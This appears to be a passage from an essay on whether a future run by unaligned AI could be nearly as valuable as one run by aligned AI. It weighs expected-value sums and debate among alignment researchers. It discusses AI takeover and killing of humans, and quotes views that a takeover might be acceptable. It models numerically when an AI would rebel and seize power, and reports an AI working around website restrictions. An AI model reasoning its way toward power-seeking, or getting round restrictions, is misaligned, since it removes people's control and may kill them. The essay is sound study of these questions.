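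Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, weighted equally, and yours is one of these. With aligned AI, your values get 1/1,000 of the weight. An unaligned AI holds $S$ sets picked at random from the million. Yours is among them with probability $S/1{,}000{,}000$, and gets $1/S$ of the weight if it is, so its expected weight is

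$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{S}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Your values therefore do 1,000 times better with aligned AI, however many sets of values the unaligned AI holds. The result is the same if we replace your values with utilitarianism.

This factor of 1,000 depends on treating everyone else's values as worthless. Suppose resources governed by any other set of values are worth 1% as much to you as resources governed by your own. The aligned future is then worth about 0.0110 and the unaligned one about 0.0100, so aligned AI is only about 10% better. The advantage becomes large again only if other people's values are usually better, by your standards, than an AI's.

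Greenblatt thinks they are. He expects people who reflect carefully and become much smarter to converge considerably. He expects less convergence with AIs, because he thinks current training would give them complicated and specific values that leave out things he cares about. He guesses that putting other humans in charge, instead of himself, would reduce the value of the future by a factor of 5 to 20, and putting unaligned AIs in charge would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. If we compare the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other, a future run by unaligned AIs is worth 20% to 25% as much as one run by other humans.

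Greenblatt thinks most people don't have to become altruists. He imagines people with 10% of all resources wanting to use vast amounts of computing power to do good, while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers might want fancy land on Earth or the coolest-looking stars, neither of which requires much computing power, so the altruists could buy most of it cheaply. This is a good answer to the figures on charity, but a society of varied AIs could make the same trades if some of them were altruists. Greenblatt accepts that selfishness would be a problem in both futures, so his argument still depends on the claim that human altruists would do more good, by his standards, than AI altruists.

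Barnett replied that if careful reflection is what counts, AIs that would reach the same conclusions as humans should be just as acceptable, and trusting only one species with the task looks arbitrary. Greenblatt agreed that he would be happy with any mind that reached those conclusions. Barnett also doubts that most ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions. Greenblatt bases his expectation on broad intuitions and some "vague historical analysis", so his confidence shouldn't be very high.

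Shah and Barnett also disagreed about why some people are utilitarians. Barnett argued that since humans aren't very utilitarian, AIs could easily match or exceed them. He compared this to building pyramids, which humans aren't obsessed with, so other minds might well build more. Shah answered that nobody wants to maximise pyramids, whereas some people are utilitarians, probably in part because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. An AI might have none of these. Barnett replied that, anecdotally, people with less emotional empathy are more likely to be explicit utilitarians. But that comparison covers only people, nearly all of whom have some empathy, so it is poor evidence about minds that might have none.

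### New generations

Barnett asked whether Shah had the same worry about future humans. We don't know their values either, and they will replace everyone now alive. Utilitarianism hardly existed in human culture 500 or 1,000 years ago, which suggests that ordinary cultural change could remove it again. If future humans' values worry us too, Barnett thinks we should focus on keeping present people alive, which AI might help us do.

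Shah said he would worry about a generation that saw glory only in war and felt a duty to enslave its enemies. But he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his. He would be fairly relaxed about genetic engineering or people who lived as computer programs. If he wanted his values to survive, he would try to spread them rather than try to keep the current generation alive.

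The comparison with generational change shows that a change of values isn't a catastrophe merely because people today wouldn't have chosen it. But generations overlap, so the old can argue with the young for decades, whereas a takeover by a superintelligence might happen once and leave no later chance to object.

Barnett's comparison is more comforting if we accept his picture of an unaligned AI. He counts any AI that doesn't share its user's or creator's preferences as unaligned, and compares it to an employee who works for wages and fits into the surrounding culture. He assumes that developers would keep training models on human ratings even if every alignment researcher resigned. Shah replied that he might well agree with Barnett about such AIs, but would call them a fair success at alignment. An AI like that probably wouldn't kill anyone. The neutrality argument is therefore most plausible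 for the AIs that alignment researchers worry about least, and has little bearing on an AI that would kill the people it works for.

### Keeping the choice

One commenter accepted that alignment might be neutral on average but still thought total utilitarians should support it, because people who lose control to AIs can't get it back. If people keep control, they can still hand it over later if AIs turn out to be moral patients who would use the universe well.

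Christiano prefers aligned AI for the same reason. In our earlier example, the option to hand over later added 0.18 to an aligned future worth 0.9, assuming that people would always use the option wisely. If they used it wisely one time in ten, it would add only 0.018.

Barnett objected that wanting to keep options open arbitrarily favours human values. In his view, the present generation can't avoid replacement. It can either die of old age and leave the world to new humans, or develop AI, which might replace it but might also let it live much longer. Greenblatt agreed that keeping options open is valuable only to someone who expects the people in control to make reasonable choices, but added that anyone who thinks both the human and the AI future would waste most of their resources should be very excited about persuading humanity to build a good successor on purpose. If alignment is otherwise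 neutral, even a small chance of success would make it better on balance.

### What ten percentage points are worth

We can put the disagreement into one sum. Let an aligned future be worth 1 and an unaligned one $u$, and let $p$ be the chance of an AI takeover. The expected value is

$$(1-p)+pu,$$

so cutting the chance of takeover by ten percentage points adds $0.1(1-u)$:

| Worth of the unaligned future | Gain from ten points less risk |
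|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | −0.02 |

Greenblatt's guesses imply a gain of 0.075 to 0.08, so granting that unaligned AIs would create something worthwhile weakens the usual case for alignment by only about a quarter. The first row might apply if the AI's workers suffered badly or if there are aliens within reach. A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay observed that a worthless AI which spread through space might stop good alien civilisations from flourishing, which could make it much worse than human extinction in a nuclear war.

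The gain from alignment depends on the average value of $u$, so uncertainty about $u$ doesn't make alignment neutral. Barnett told Shah that he put the chance of alignment work being harmful, on the total utilitarian view, at more than 30% and perhaps more than 40%. Suppose the future people would make is worth 1, and the unaligned future has a 40% chance of being worth 1.2 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. The unaligned future is then worth 0.48 on average, so cutting the risk of it by ten percentage points still gains 0.052. The gain would disappear if the unaligned future were worth 2.5 in the good case.

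Barnett gives some reasons to think it could be. Humans seem to prefer a small, rich population to a large one with modest incomes, while unaligned AIs might become vastly more numerous. The AIs might also get more good experience out of each unit of energy. These are reasons for a total utilitarian to take 2.5 seriously, but they don't amount to an estimate.

Another reader of Christiano's essay argued for a high value of $u$ even if the AI did want paperclips. The reader wrote that paperclip maximisers are "not really that bad". They would prefer not to become paperclips, but took comfort that humanity would have left a permanent mark on the universe. They added that our descendants in a million years will have strange values anyway, which might seem just as ridiculous to us.

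Someone else answered with the example of a caveman seeing modern life. He would be horrified that we don't live in caves, until he learned that we have houses, which give better shelter. Both he and we want shelter, whereas paperclips serve nothing that either of us wants. The first reader thought the example too mild, since uploaded or redesigned minds might differ from us much more than we differ from cavemen.

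Christiano replied that he had encountered the reader's view a few times but thought it was rare, and that most of the disagreement was about quantity. He wrote that if paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, they would be nearly as bad as extinction, and avoiding them would be nearly as important. By our calculation, avoiding them would be half as important, because the gain falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The reader suggested that paperclips might be 99% of the way to flourishing, which would reduce the gain to 0.001. Very few people would place so high a value on a mark that nobody will ever see.

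### The people who would die

None of these calculations gives special weight to the people a takeover would kill. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, reject the charge that they oppose AI out of prejudice. They too hope for a future of strange and wonderful minds, but they think a rush to superintelligence would ruin that hope and kill countless people alive today, "who deserve life and happiness and freedom too".

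Barnett agrees that these deaths are the main reason why extinction by AI would be bad. But he doesn't think they would be far worse than billions of people dying from ageing over several decades, which will happen if we don't extend lifespans. The timing makes a large difference, though, because if eight billion people have 40 years left on average, killing them now takes 320 billion years of life. Killing also wrongs its victims in a way that ageing doesn't.

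In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that what is wrong with a paperclip maximiser killing everyone has little to do with paperclips. An all-powerful total utilitarian would also kill everyone, at least in theory, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn atoms into pleasure. Anyone who objects to the killing must therefore care about more than what ends up filling the galaxy. Carlsmith thinks we should give some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it, even when their aims seem pointless to us.

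Carlsmith illustrates this with a thought experiment that Yudkowsky once gave the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Fridman is trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens. Suppose the aliens are peaceful, never suffer, and spend everything they have on paperclips. Fridman would rather see their resources go to something more fun, but Carlsmith still thinks Fridman should probably escape to another planet and leave their factories alone.

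The same attitude implies different responses to the two worries about AI that Carlsmith separates. An AI that tries to kill people violates the most basic rules that let agents with different values live together, and people may use force to defend themselves. Now suppose the paperclip sect grows rich through honest trade until it controls most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps a large, secure territory. Carlsmith would regard the wasted galaxies as a catastrophic loss, but compares the situation to losing a race to settle uninhabited land. Distant galaxies don't belong to us, so we may compete for them, but we would have much less justification for violence.

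Another objection to letting an unaligned AI take over because total value might be higher is that billions of people would lose their lives or their say in the future without having agreed to it. One reader told Barnett that accepting a takeover on those grounds seemed to belong with committing crimes for utilitarian reasons. Christiano thinks that allowing a takeover would be a serious and irreversible decision for a society, and probably a mistake even if the AI spared billions of people.

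But if consent matters, it matters for AIs too. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what all of humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Carlsmith asks why only humans should have a say. He thinks that if we already share the world with AIs that are moral patients, different values alone don't justify excluding them. He wouldn't tolerate an AI that wanted to keep slaves or torture people in its own territory. But a peaceful one that wanted to make paperclips there could have a legitimate claim to some resources, and perhaps to some influence.

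### Whether a little kindness would save us

An AI with mostly alien goals might still care very slightly about people. Christiano raised this in the discussion of Soares's 2023 essay on cosmopolitan values. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but rejected the claim that the AI would care so little about us that it would use us for our atoms. People care a little about what other creatures want, even powerless ones, and he saw no strong reason why AIs couldn't do the same.

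The AI's concern for us could be tiny. Christiano mentions a trillionth of the universe's resources. A trillionth of the energy from the Milky Way's 100 billion stars is a tenth of what one star gives off, and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. But a faint want would protect us only if a small amount were enough to satisfy it, or if each further amount mattered less to the AI, as we saw with the AI that had several wants.

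In Soares's rough summary, Christiano reasoned that humans are the only minds of this kind we have seen and they turned out slightly kind, so we might start with even odds that another kind of mind would too. By this reasoning, the peculiarities of human evolution could lower the probability to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%. Yudkowsky has listed about ten such peculiarities, including our ancestors' need to trade favours, but Christiano didn't find the list convincing. Still, a single example is weak support for even odds, especially when it is a highly social species.

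Soares also denied that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano described. He said he might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish eventually rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. Similarly, an AI that cared about us slightly might remake us into something we would hate. Christiano answered that if ordinary people tried to help some creatures and saw that the creatures hated it, they would try something else. Another commenter added that anyone afraid of getting it wrong could leave the creatures alone.

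A third commenter gave a less comforting example. This person loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without them. People can care about how animals live without wanting them to continue to exist. Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, and thought a quick death might be better than what the two together would produce. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about us in ways that conflicted with our own wishes, and disputed only the claim that it would be indifferent.

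On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares later answered that AIs won't care about us "in the way that matters". They warn against treating niceness as a single scale, as if an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice and would therefore leave us a respectable share of the future. The AI might act nicely for many different reasons, few of which would lead it to leave us that share. This is a good reason not to infer an AI's deeper motives from how nicely it acts, but it doesn't show that AIs are unlikely to care about us slightly.

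Whether total utilitarians are right matters a great deal to people alive today. An AI that left humanity one solar system and wasted the other 100 billion stars in the galaxy would spare nearly everything most of us care about, but a total utilitarian would think it did almost as much damage as an AI that killed us.

### Following instructions

Most of these arguments assume that some AI will end up deciding how to use the galaxies. In a 2025 essay, written shortly before he started work at Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that developers don't need to build an AI fit to make that decision. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI which pursued long-term goals as hard as possible would need exactly the right ones. He wants AIs that follow instructions and don't resist shutdown or seize power, and thinks they can behave this way with much less perfect motives.

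How an AI judges its own actions matters most for this purpose. Before acting, it should check whether the action follows its instructions, and refrain if it doesn't. It shouldn't try to maximise the amount of instruction-following in the world, since that could give it a reason to take over and issue easy instructions. Carlsmith compares this check to a rule against lying, which may lead someone to refuse to tell a lie now even if that means telling five later.

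An AI could have odd reasons for refusing to do harm and still refuse reliably. Image-recognition software makes mistakes no person would make, yet it is dependable enough for many uses. Similarly, Carlsmith says an AI has to behave safely only in the situations it actually meets and at the level of ability it has.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values obedience at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and has an aversion to seizing power that subtracts 20 from the value of any attempt. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, attempting it is worth $50-20=30$, and the AI obeys. If better technology raises the chance to 95%, an attempt is worth 75, and the AI rebels. Any aversion above 35, whether 36 or 90, would have prevented this, so developers have a lot of room for error. They can also keep the AI obedient by limiting its opportunities, so that its chance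 of success stays low.

But the AI might find a route to power that doesn't trigger its aversion at all, which would be worth the full 95. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. People will want AIs that pursue real results over months or years, and an AI told to make money without breaking the law has a reason to look for harmful but technically legal schemes. In 2026, Claude worked around restrictions on real websites. The stakes were small, but a plan like Carlsmith's depends on AIs not doing this when they could gain power.

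Carlsmith adds that alien motives would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that his argument doesn't help with AIs that fake good behaviour in training. He writes that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". He hopes to get a lot of safety research out of moderately capable AIs first, then stop depending on such motives as soon as possible. If this worked, people could spend the galaxies on themselves, as Barnett expects, or later give some of them to AIs with better ideas. Nobody would have to write down a perfect set of values first.
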